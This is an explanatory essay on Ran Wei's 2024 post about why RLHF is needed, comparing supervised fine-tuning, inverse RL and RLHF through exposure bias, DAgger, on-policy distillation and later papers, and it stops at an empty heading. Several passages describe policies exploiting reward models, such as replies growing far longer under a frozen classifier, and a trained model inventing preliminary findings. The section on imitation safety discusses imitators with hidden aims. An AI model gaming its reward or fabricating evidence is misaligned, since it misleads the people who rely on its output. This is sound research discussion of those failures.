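# Ran Wei's "Why do we need RLHF? Imitation, inverse RL, and the role of reward"

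## What does the essay ask, and what does it answer?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by choosing one token after another. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces a model that continues documents. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (in print July 2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, to John McCain and to the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same pretrained model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

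In the recipe that OpenAI made standard with its InstructGPT model in 2022, the further training has two main parts. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers, called demonstrations, and the model learns to give those answers high probability. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF takes far more computing, data and time than SFT. Lambert also warns that training can optimize the score too far, since the reward model only approximates what people want.

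Ran Wei's essay *Why do we need RLHF?* (2024) starts by asking whether developers can drop the reward model and reinforcement learning if they do supervised fine-tuning well enough.

Wei published the essay on 15 January 2024 on LatentObservations, a blog under the account name ran-weii, and posted a condensed version on 3 February to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Only the blog version has the summary table, the formulas for RLHF and a closing section on replacing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with inverse reinforcement learning.

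When Wei wrote the essay, people were debating whether RLHF needed a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, because direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, had quickly succeeded without either. DPO trains a model directly on human comparisons. Wei approaches the question indirectly, through an older method called inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL), which infers a reward function, a rule for scoring actions, from demonstrations. Inverse RL uses the same kind of data as SFT and much of the same machinery as RLHF, so comparing all three helps separate the contribution of the reward from that of the human comparisons.

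### Three methods on one prompt

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives two possible replies to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old". Reply A is accurate and reads like an encyclopedia entry about the Apollo program. Reply B is about people who built a special rocket, walked around on the moon and came home safely. We can add a reply C, which begins like B but then keeps repeating that the astronauts walked around and never gets to their return home.

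Suppose an annotator has written reply B as a demonstration. Wei describes SFT in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which a model chooses its next action. The state $s$ is the text so far and the action $a$ is the next token. SFT looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The objective is to maximise the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token the annotator wrote, taken over every position in the set of demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$. If the annotator wrote "rocket" after "People built a special" and the model gives that token a probability of 0.5, the position contributes about −0.69. Raising the probability to 0.9 raises the contribution to about −0.11. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and roboticists call it behavioural cloning. Pretraining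 uses the same objective on different text.

Replies A and C do not appear in the formula. They lose probability only because B gains it, and the formula does not distinguish A, a decent answer that is too advanced for its reader, from C, a broken one. Also, every state $s$ is text that a person wrote, whereas in use the model has to continue its own text. Wei, like much of the literature, calls this mismatch exposure bias. Small mistakes can lead the model into unfamiliar text, where it makes more mistakes.

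Inverse RL keeps the demonstrations and changes what the training searches for:

$$\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \hat{\pi}(a\mid s;R)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{\pi}=\arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

In the constraint on the right, $R$ is a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and $P$ is the dynamics, the rule that determines the next state. A robot's dynamics are physics, but *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) points out that a language model's are trivial, because the next state is the old text with the new token on the end. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The constraint requires the policy $\hat{\pi}$ to be the one that collects the most total discounted reward. The left-hand side is the SFT objective, except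 that the search is now over reward functions. Inverse RL picks the reward function whose best policy makes the annotator's text most probable.

If the reward measured only accuracy, replies A and B would score the same, so the best policy would not favour B and the annotator's choice would look random. A reward that also gives credit for words a small child knows makes B the best reply available and fits the demonstration better. Read literally, the constraint yields a policy that only takes top-scoring actions, so any imperfect demonstration would have probability zero. Working versions soften the constraint so that better actions are only more probable. The advantage over SFT is that a reward function also covers text nobody demonstrated, including reply C, so the policy can get feedback on its own writing.

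RLHF changes the data by having annotators choose between two replies instead of writing one. With *Llama 2* (2023), for example, annotators wrote a prompt and picked the better of two replies sampled from different versions of the model. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and then gathered more than a million comparisons.

Wei treats a whole reply as one action here, where the earlier formulas had one action per token. Call the prompt $x$, the preferred reply $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. The reward model rests on an assumption about how people choose:

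$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)$$

The probability that a person prefers one reply depends only on $\Delta$, the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Training adjusts $R$ to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood again, applied to choices between answers instead of to the answers themselves. If most annotators prefer B to A, B ends up with the higher reward. Adding the same number to both rewards leaves the formula unchanged, so their absolute values have no meaning.

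The second step trains the policy against the reward model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's replies to the prompts. The second term penalizes the model for differing from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model RLHF starts from, which is usually the one produced by SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

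This objective has an exact solution, which Wei gives in a follow-up post, *reward in rlhf* (2024). The trained policy's probability for each reply is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(R/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives replies A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the reward model scores them 0, 2 and −2. With $\beta=1$, the trained policy gives B about 78%, A 21% and C less than 1%. With $\beta=4$, the penalty keeps the policy much closer to the reference model, and A remains the most likely at 52%, with B at 43%. In both cases C becomes less likely because its score is low, a kind of negative feedback that SFT cannot give.

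### Wei's answer

The blog version condenses the comparison into a table of two questions.

| Method | Can it correct exposure bias? | Can it outperform its data? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | No |
| Inverse RL | Yes | No |
| RLHF | Yes | Yes |

The first column follows from who writes the text during training. Under SFT, someone other than the policy always writes it. Under inverse RL and RLHF, the policy generates its own text, which is then scored, so it trains on the situations it will meet in use. For RLHF, the "yes" depends on a reward model that scores those situations correctly, and Wei soon had doubts about that. In a follow-up post dated 2 February 2024, the day before the essay reached the Alignment Forum, Wei argues that comparisons train the reward model only on the replies people compared and give no assurance about others.

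Both SFT and inverse RL take the demonstrations as the standard of success. A perfect SFT model would write just like its annotators, including when they write badly, and inverse RL looks for a reward under which the annotators' demonstrations are already optimal. Training on human comparisons of replies can, at least in principle, produce a model that does better than its annotators, because people can recognize a better reply than they could write. For example, someone who could never have written a good explanation for a child can still see which of two explanations suits a child better. Wei points out that the inventors of RLHF wanted from the start to let people define the goal of a task they cannot perform well themselves.

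Wei's answer to the opening question is narrower than the table alone would suggest. The table supports two reasons for RLHF, which are to outperform the demonstrations and to correct exposure bias. Outperforming the demonstrations requires an accurate reward model and demonstrations with room for improvement. Wei thinks the first is "highly unlikely", because policies learn to exploit the flaws of reward models, and is unsure of the second, given how much effort companies put into their fine-tuning data. The remaining reason is exposure bias. Wei writes that it is "possible" that much of what RLHF gains comes from correcting it, and the follow-up post calls it the bigger problem in practice.

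The evidence for this last step is thin, consisting of one figure from the Llama 2 paper that plots the reward scores of successive models. Wei observes that the SFT model already scores close to the RLHF models and far above a model labelled "Mix", which Wei takes to be the pretrained one. But the figure's caption describes a progression from SFT models towards RLHF and mentions no pretrained model. Meta's researchers also drew nearly the opposite lesson, that the skill of the best annotators limits SFT, while people can usefully judge answers that are better than any they could write.

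Sun had already published half of the thesis in October 2023, arguing that RLHF beats SFT for the same reason that inverse RL beats behavioural cloning: training on the policy's own output keeps errors from compounding. Sun even classified RLHF as a form of inverse RL. Wei separates the two because inverse RL learns from demonstrations and RLHF learns from comparisons. This distinction allows for the second column and the doubt about it. It also leads to the blog version's closing question: if inverse RL fixes the main problem, why not use it in place of SFT? Wei notes that some researchers already have, and names computation as a major obstacle for large models. Inverse RL has to sample new text from the model every time it updates the reward, whereas RLHF can train its reward model once per round.

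Wei writes little about human values, which may surprise readers who come from AI safety. The essay treats reward as a training tool, a way to give a policy feedback on text that nobody demonstrated. Wei mentions in passing that one could inspect a learned reward to understand what motivated the expert, then turns to exposure bias. Wei hardly discusses whether a reward model captures what people care about, or which people. The formulas use a single $R$ for all annotators, so they can't distinguish a lasting disagreement between two annotators from noise. The follow-up post touches on mixed preferences, though Wei regards aggregating them as more a matter for stakeholders than for algorithm design. The essay is therefore only indirectly relevant to value learning, the project of getting machines to learn what people want from data about people instead of from hand-written rules.

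### RLHF in 2026

Wei wrote the essay before developers turned to reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass its tests. This method needs no reward model, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. Some developers have dropped RLHF as a result. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says RLHF was omitted because every prompt in the training data had an unambiguous automatic check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes training on preferences as good for taste but poor for correctness, and says it is often left out.

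RLHF is still used where no such check exists. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that starts with SFT, continues through reasoning, coding and agent work, and ends with RLHF for open-ended quality. That last stage raised the model's win rate on a creative writing test from 38.6% to 53.0% without new human labels. Anthropic still uses human judges, though. The system card for its June 2026 model, Claude Fable 5, lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to crowd workers.

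## Does a model that only imitates go wrong on its own output?

Wei's claim that SFT cannot correct exposure bias is based on a result about behavioural cloning in robotics that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) added a remedy.

Suppose a policy learns to steer a car from recordings of an expert driver. In situations the expert encounters, the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$. A drive lasts $T$ steps, and a bad step adds at most 1 to the total loss. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected total loss would be at most $T\varepsilon$. But a wrong turn of the wheel can put the car somewhere the expert never went, where the recordings don't show what to do. In the worst case, every later step is bad too.

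The chance that the first mistake has happened by step $t$ is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Adding this up over the drive gives the expected number of bad steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^{t}\big]\;\approx\;\frac{T^{2}\varepsilon}{2}$$

The approximation holds while $T\varepsilon$ is small. With $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the sum is about 4.9 bad steps. If someone puts the car back on the road immediately after each mistake, it is $T\varepsilon=0.1$. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises the total to 18.8 without these corrections and 0.2 with them.

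Ross and Bagnell's general bound is the expert's own cost plus $T^2\varepsilon$, and for some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the length. In a 2006 example from Kääriäinen that is close to what a language model does, a program learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, then has to run on its own predictions. The formula for that case gives about 4.7 mistakes for the same $T$ and $\varepsilon$.

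The remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner drives, and the expert labels every situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. These labels join the training data, a new policy learns from all of it, and the cycle repeats. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$ plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can steer back within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant, but beside a cliff it can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic in $T$ again.

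Sun applies both bounds to language models and notes that the linear one requires an expert who answers questions about the learner's own output. RLHF replaces that expert with a reward model, so the linear bound applies only to the extent that the reward model can be trusted.

### Do language models drift like cars?

Wei concedes that the analogy is loose. A badly trained driving policy wanders off the road or keeps repeating its last action. Language models usually stay roughly on course, but they can get stuck repeating whole phrases, as in the moon landing reply that never reaches the astronauts' return. Researchers call this text degeneration. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019), which Wei cites, found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable. That looks like a compounding error, but the paper also found far less repetition when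 the program picked tokens at random from among the likelier ones instead of searching for the most probable text. The repetition therefore depends partly on how the program picks tokens, and Wei says there is no consensus on the cause.

Wei's other evidence also predates 2024 and comes from models that developers have long since replaced. Arora and colleagues (2022) found that a model accumulated more error over its own text than it would have if its error per token had stayed as low as on human text. The standard test of a language model doesn't detect this excess because it uses only human text.

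He et al. (2019) found nearly the opposite. They had models continue openings written by people and openings the models had generated themselves. If errors compound, the human openings should lead to much better continuations. The difference was limited and did not seem to grow as the text went on. The researchers attributed this to the models' ability to recover.

Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a given number is prime. The models often gave a wrong answer and then made up a false justification for it. When the researchers showed them the false claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognized 87%. Wei takes this as a sign that exposure bias may underlie some hallucinations. It's awkward evidence for the essay's thesis, though, because both models had already been through RLHF. If their early mistakes were causing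 the later ones, then RLHF as OpenAI practised it in 2023 had not fixed the problem.

More recent work studies exposure bias mostly in distillation, where a smaller student model learns from the output of a larger teacher. *DistillLens* (2026) still finds a measurable bias in students that learn from fixed teacher-written text. Methods that train the student on its own text did better in those experiments but took longer to run. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) uses much the same argument as the 2010 work to derive a quadratic worst case for students that learn long chains of reasoning, but it doesn't measure how large the errors are in practice. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) says that exposure bias in distillation had largely lacked a systematic theory, and offers a way to reduce the bias without sampling any text from the student. If that holds up widely, training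 on the model's own output is only one of the possible ways to reduce the bias.

### When longer text does no extra harm

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) raises the most serious theoretical objection. The older bound holds the error per step fixed as the text gets longer. But a longer demonstration also contains more to learn from, and training with the SFT loss makes use of that extra information.

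SFT works token by token, but the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole reply, so it fits a distribution over complete replies. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set of policies $\Pi$ that includes the expert's, and sees $n$ complete demonstrations. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the learner's distribution over replies and the expert's is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, which has no explicit dependence on the reply length $T$.

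The next step is to turn this distance into a loss of quality. Take an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they have been through identical situations. The chance that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same whether we follow the learner's path or the expert's, and the demonstrations cover the expert's. The learner doesn't have to know what to do off the path if it hardly ever leaves it. Foster and colleagues arrive at

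$$\text{reward lost}\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a reply can earn. If a person gives the whole reply one score between 0 and 1, then $R=1$ and length makes no difference. If every token can earn up to 1, then $R=T$ and the loss grows in proportion to length, which is the rate DAgger was supposed to be needed for.

In the experiments, the policies controlled a simulated walking robot and played the Atari game BeamRider. Longer episodes did not increase the loss, and in BeamRider the loss fell slightly. In simplified tests with text-generating transformers, quality also depended little on length, though Foster and colleagues call those results more nuanced.

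The guarantee holds only if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as transformer language models do, and total reward is capped. The learner's set of policies must also include the expert's, and training must find the policy in that set that best fits the demonstrations.

The formula also holds only for an expert who never varies, and people who write answers vary. For a variable expert, the loss shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. It still doesn't depend on length if each reply gets a single score. If rewards accrue token by token, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, as in the older theory. But Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case no imitation method avoids this growth, even if it queries the expert about the learner's own states, so the growth is not a reason to prefer DAgger to SFT.

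The assumption that the learner could represent the expert is harder to defend. A small model can't reproduce everything that a person or a much larger model might write. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case and finds that the error again depends on the length of the reply. It compares the trained model with the best model in the set that training chooses from. If the best model's squared distance from the expert is 0.0001, ordinary next-token training on 1,000-token replies can produce a model whose squared distance is around 0.1. In worse cases, training learns nothing useful, even though the set contains a good model.

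Rohatgi and colleagues can repair those worst cases by modifying the objective, but any objective that adds up a loss for each token, including those used in online imitation methods such as DAgger, leads to growth proportional to length. A statistical method avoids this growth but is impractical to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can do much better for a simple class of language models.

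These results suggest that exposure bias is a problem of capacity. It should have little effect on a large model imitating text well within its abilities, and more on a small model imitating a much stronger writer. The 2026 papers find it in student models imitating teachers, which fits, but that is also mainly where they looked. Wei's table gives "No" as the answer to whether SFT can correct exposure bias, but "Not always, and it may not need to" would be more accurate.

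### A remedy without human comparisons

In practice, developers now have a direct descendant of DAgger for language models, called on-policy distillation. The student writes a reply, and a stronger teacher model grades every token of it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) names DAgger as an inspiration and uses this penalty for each token $a$ that follows the text $s$:

$$\log \pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid s)-\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)$$

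If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the penalty is 3.9. If both probabilities are 0.5, the penalty is zero. The average penalty over the student's own text is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from RLHF's penalty term, except that the teacher replaces the reference model and the divergence is the whole objective.

One of the company's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong lines of thought. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from what the student had already written. A reward for the final answer alone would have indicated that the student had failed, but not where.

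The best-known result comes from the Qwen3 team and is quoted by Thinking Machines Lab. A student model that had only imitated teacher-written text solved 55.0% of the problems in AIME'24, a mathematics competition. Further training by reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. The reinforcement learning here was for mathematical reasoning, so the comparison isn't with RLHF.

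Thinking Machines Lab then ran its own version. A student that scored 60% reached 70% after about 77,000 prompts. The company extrapolated from earlier results to estimate that reaching 70% by imitating more teacher-written text would take about two million. Part of the gain may have come from a change of teacher, since a different model had written the original training text. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless treats the replication as independent confirmation that the method is efficient. Fu, Huang and colleagues see a shared shift towards the method, or close variants of it, in recent reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5.

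DAgger assumes that the expert knows what to do wherever the learner ends up, but a teacher model may be poor at continuing a weaker model's half-finished reasoning. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) addresses this by training the teacher on openings written by the student before distillation begins. In the two comparisons that controlled for the amount of teacher training, this produced stronger students than giving the teacher ordinary extra training on the task.

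None of this needs human comparisons or a learned reward model. If RLHF's main benefit were correcting exposure bias, as Wei suggests it might be, a developer with a good teacher could get that benefit more cheaply without RLHF. Exposure bias is a reason to train a model on its own output, and RLHF is one of several ways to do that. The limitation is that the teacher must first acquire its abilities. Thinking Machines Lab's teacher in the mathematics experiment had itself been through reinforcement learning.

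### Is imitation a safer way to learn values?

Imitation is a flawed way to learn values because it copies the annotators' prejudices along with their values, and the objective doesn't distinguish the parts they would take back on reflection. The copy can also be shallow. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier research in which student models learned a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy. A model could presumably learn to sound considerate without being considerate in the same way.

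Imitation has the advantage of giving a model no incentive to search for actions that no demonstrator would take. A policy trained to maximize reward has that incentive whenever such an action scores well, and some of these actions are harmful. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter apply a related argument to far more capable systems and conclude that advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction. They also reply to six counterarguments, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator.

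The forum post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* makes an argument of that type. People plan, so a model that imitates human decisions well enough should end up containing something like a planning process, which might pursue aims of its own. This seems most worrying when the imitation is imperfect, since a faithful copy of someone's planning would presumably include their goals. Exposure bias is relevant because a model whose own output has led it into a situation the demonstrators never faced may well do things they would not do. Nothing in the training steers such errors towards harm, as a flawed reward can, but they may still be harmful.

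The penalty in RLHF provides some of the safety of imitation, since the reference model is itself an imitator. In *RL but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue that this protection is weaker than it seems. An imitator that cannot confidently predict what the demonstrator would do in an unfamiliar situation has to give bad actions some probability, and reinforcement learning can exploit that. Suppose the reference model would write a particular harmful reply one time in a thousand, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above every other reply. With the penalty weight $\beta$ at 1, the best policy under the RLHF objective writes that reply about 96% of the time. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues propose building on an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, so that the demonstrator handles unfamiliar cases, as in DAgger.

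## What does a reward learned from demonstrations add?

On-policy distillation requires a teacher that can grade anything the student writes. Inverse RL tries to learn such a grader, a reward function, from the demonstrations. In each round, the model writes replies, and the training program raises the reward of the demonstrations, lowers the reward of the model's replies, and retrains the model on the new reward. Once the model writes like the annotators, the increases and decreases cancel and the reward stops changing.

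Wei's follow-up post of 2 February 2024 gives the formula for one update. Let $\pi$ be the best policy under the current reward, with RLHF's penalty for straying from the reference model. To make a demonstration $y$ more probable, the program changes the reward in the direction

$$\nabla_R \log \pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla R(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla R(x,\tilde y)\big]\Big)$$

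Here $\nabla R(x,y)$ is the change to the reward model's parameters that raises the score of reply $y$ fastest. The second term averages the same quantity over the replies the policy currently writes, and the minus sign pushes their scores down.

### The reply that nobody compared

Take the three moon landing replies again, but suppose the reader is now an adult, so the annotator writes reply A, the encyclopedia-style one. B is the children's version and C is the one that gets stuck repeating itself. Let the reward be a table with one number per reply, all of them zero. With a uniform reference model and $\beta=1$, the policy writes each reply a third of the time, and the update is

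$$(1,0,0)-\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right)=\left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13\right)$$

If the program adds this to the table, the new best policy writes A 58% of the time and B and C 21% of the time each. C's reward fell even though no annotator ever saw it, because the policy was writing C and the demonstration was something different.

In RLHF, the annotator instead picks A over B. The gradients of the log-probabilities of A and B both contain the average over the policy's own replies, which cancels because the loss depends only on the difference between the two. This leaves $\nabla R(A)-\nabla R(B)$, multiplied by the probability the reward model gave to the opposite choice, which is 1/2 at the start. The update to the rewards of A, B and C is therefore $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,0)$, and the new best policy writes A about half the time, C 31% and B 19%. The broken reply C is now more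 likely than the decent reply B, because the comparison lowered B's reward and left C's at zero.

This is the mathematics behind Wei's doubt that RLHF's reward model can correct exposure bias. The table exaggerates the problem because a real reward model is a neural network that scores all replies with the same parameters. C begins like B, so lowering B's score would probably lower C's too. If C had resembled A, its score might have gone up.

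C can also enter the data. If the model writes C 31% of the time and the developers keep collecting comparisons of on-policy responses, an annotator will soon see it. Wei's essay mentions that Meta retrained Llama 2's reward model every week, and the follow-up post ends by arguing that getting relevant feedback quickly matters more than the choice of algorithm. The cancelled term is therefore mainly a problem when RLHF uses a fixed set of comparisons.

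### Does it work on language models?

In early 2024, Wei could point to one language-model example, a method that let the model delete its own tokens with a backspace. Several groups have since tried the full loop. Most of them train a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own replies, and reward the model for replies it classifies as demonstrations.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, compared this approach with SFT on the same demonstrations. GPT-5.1, rather than humans, wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adult readers and half for children. The model they trained was small, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Their method, PARED, reduces each reply to eight numbers: its length, a larger model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the proportions of several topics. A simple classifier uses these numbers, their squares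 and their products to estimate the probability that a reply is a demonstration. The reward is the logarithm of that probability. PARED repeatedly refits the classifier as the policy changes.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared the trained models' replies with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. The table gives the trained models' win rates, leaving out ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
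|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED did worse than SFT when it replaced SFT but helped when it was applied after SFT, so SFT had evidently not used everything in the demonstrations. PARED's worse result as a replacement depended on one feature, length. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the eight numbers, PARED without SFT reached 84.6%.

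The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from another model, so the reward does not rest on the demonstrations alone. To test the effect of the scores by themselves, Wiliński and colleagues started from the SFT model and maximized only the average of the two scores. The win rate fell to 73.8%, which suggests that the demonstrations contributed something. But when they repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B, maximizing the scores gave a much higher win rate than PARED, 75.9% against 61.8%.

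Wei suggested that inverse RL might be harder to exploit than RLHF because it updates the reward along with the policy. PARED tests this. When the classifier was frozen after its first fit, average reply length grew from 574 tokens after SFT to 1,480, though the demonstrations averaged only 532. The classifier rated the model's replies as more typical of GPT-5.1 than GPT-5.1's own, and the win rate was 58.1%. With refitting, length stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was the 85.8% in the table. Without the length feature, freezing made hardly any difference, so refitting helped by keeping the model from exploiting reply length. A single language model did all the judging, and the reported uncertainty doesn't include variation between training runs.

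Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, replaced the hand-picked features with a whole language model that acts as the judge. The model in training reasons before it answers, but the judge is given only the question and the final answer. It estimates the probability that the answer is a reference answer, meaning a demonstration without any reasoning, and that probability is the only reward. For three tasks, the researchers had a program that could check answers. They left it out of the judge-based training so that they could measure whether the judge had learned to reward correct answers.

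| Task | SFT | Reward from judge | Reward from checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Combine given numbers to reach a target | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Work out a molecule's formula from a text code | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

The judge-based runs trained for longer than the checker-based ones, so the last two columns are not directly comparable. The gap between SFT and the judge on multiplication is too large for training length to matter, but it is poor evidence about exposure bias, because the product of two four-digit numbers has at most eight digits, which leaves little room for errors to build up in the answer. SFT more likely failed because the reference answers contain no working, so it taught the model to write the product directly. A reward for the answer lets the model find its own working. SFT did better on the molecule task,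 where Bou and colleagues think explicit reasoning may matter less.

They also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. Biomedical researchers who saw a real abstract next to a generated one mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time. Before training the figure was 44%, and for three leading commercial models it was between 21% and 37%. The training succeeded as imitation, but the model's abstracts also began to cite preliminary findings to support their hypotheses. The model had only a title, so it must have made these findings up, and a judge that rewards resemblance to real proposals doesn't penalize that.

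Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, started from the same gradient as Wei. They found that training became unstable when the judge saw one answer at a time, because a judge facing a good imitator can only guess. Their judge instead compares the model's answer with the expert's and may declare a tie. On poetry, their largest model won 25.0% of comparisons with the expert's poem, against 5.9% after SFT. On mathematics it scored 57.5%, against 42.3% after SFT and 66.2% with a checker. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) tested a method called R-AIRL. With the best version picked for each setting, it beat SFT in seven of nine. SFT did better with Llama 3.1 8B on a medical test and on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro (47.2% against 43.3%).

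### Is SFT already a form of inverse RL?

The comparison with SFT is less clear-cut than these experiments make it look. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that SFT is a special case of an existing inverse RL method, inverse soft Q-learning. That method searches for a function $Q(s,a)$, which is the reward for writing token $a$ after text $s$ plus the value of the text that results. A language model already computes one number for each possible next token, called a logit. If we read the logits as $Q$, the usual formula for turning them into probabilities becomes

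$$\log \pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of the text so far. The reward for a token is $Q$ minus the value of the text it leads to.

Consider a demonstration of two tokens. Call the values of the text $V_0$ before the first token and $V_1$ before the second, and let the value be zero at the end. Inverse Q-learning maximizes the demonstration's total reward minus the starting value:

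$$(Q_0-V_1)+(Q_1-0)-V_0=(Q_0-V_0)+(Q_1-V_1)=\log\pi(a_0\mid s_0)+\log\pi(a_1\mid s_1)$$

The right-hand side is the SFT objective. The same regrouping works for any length, as long as later rewards count in full ($\gamma=1$) and the method puts no extra penalty on the reward function. The three-reply example is a small case of this, because $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$ is also the step SFT would take on a table of three logits.

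Wei's table has "No" for SFT and "Yes" for inverse RL on exposure bias, but the proof shows that a method's name doesn't determine the answer. SFT also lowers the probability of tokens the model would have chosen, but only at points in text that someone else wrote, while the loop lowers the probability of whole replies that the model wrote itself. Wei's later post, *Introducing CleanIL for Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lists inverse Q-learning among the methods that work offline, from a fixed dataset. The "Yes" should therefore apply only to inverse RL that samples from the policy.

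A model trained by SFT thus provides a reward for every token, and Li and colleagues used it for further training. They set each token's reward to its log-probability under the finished SFT model minus its log-probability under a copy saved halfway through SFT. Across four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the further-trained model beat the SFT model in 55% to 67% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Without the subtraction, it won 40% to 51%. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the reward without the subtraction favours short replies.

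This improvement is puzzling because, under the proof's assumptions, the SFT model is already the best policy for the recovered reward. *Generalist Reward Models* (2025), which also treats logits as $Q$, argues that reinforcement learning corrects compounding errors and proves a better error bound. That would support Wei's argument. But subtracting the halfway copy also pushes the model further in the direction SFT was already moving it, which may account for some of the gain.

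### The cost of sampling

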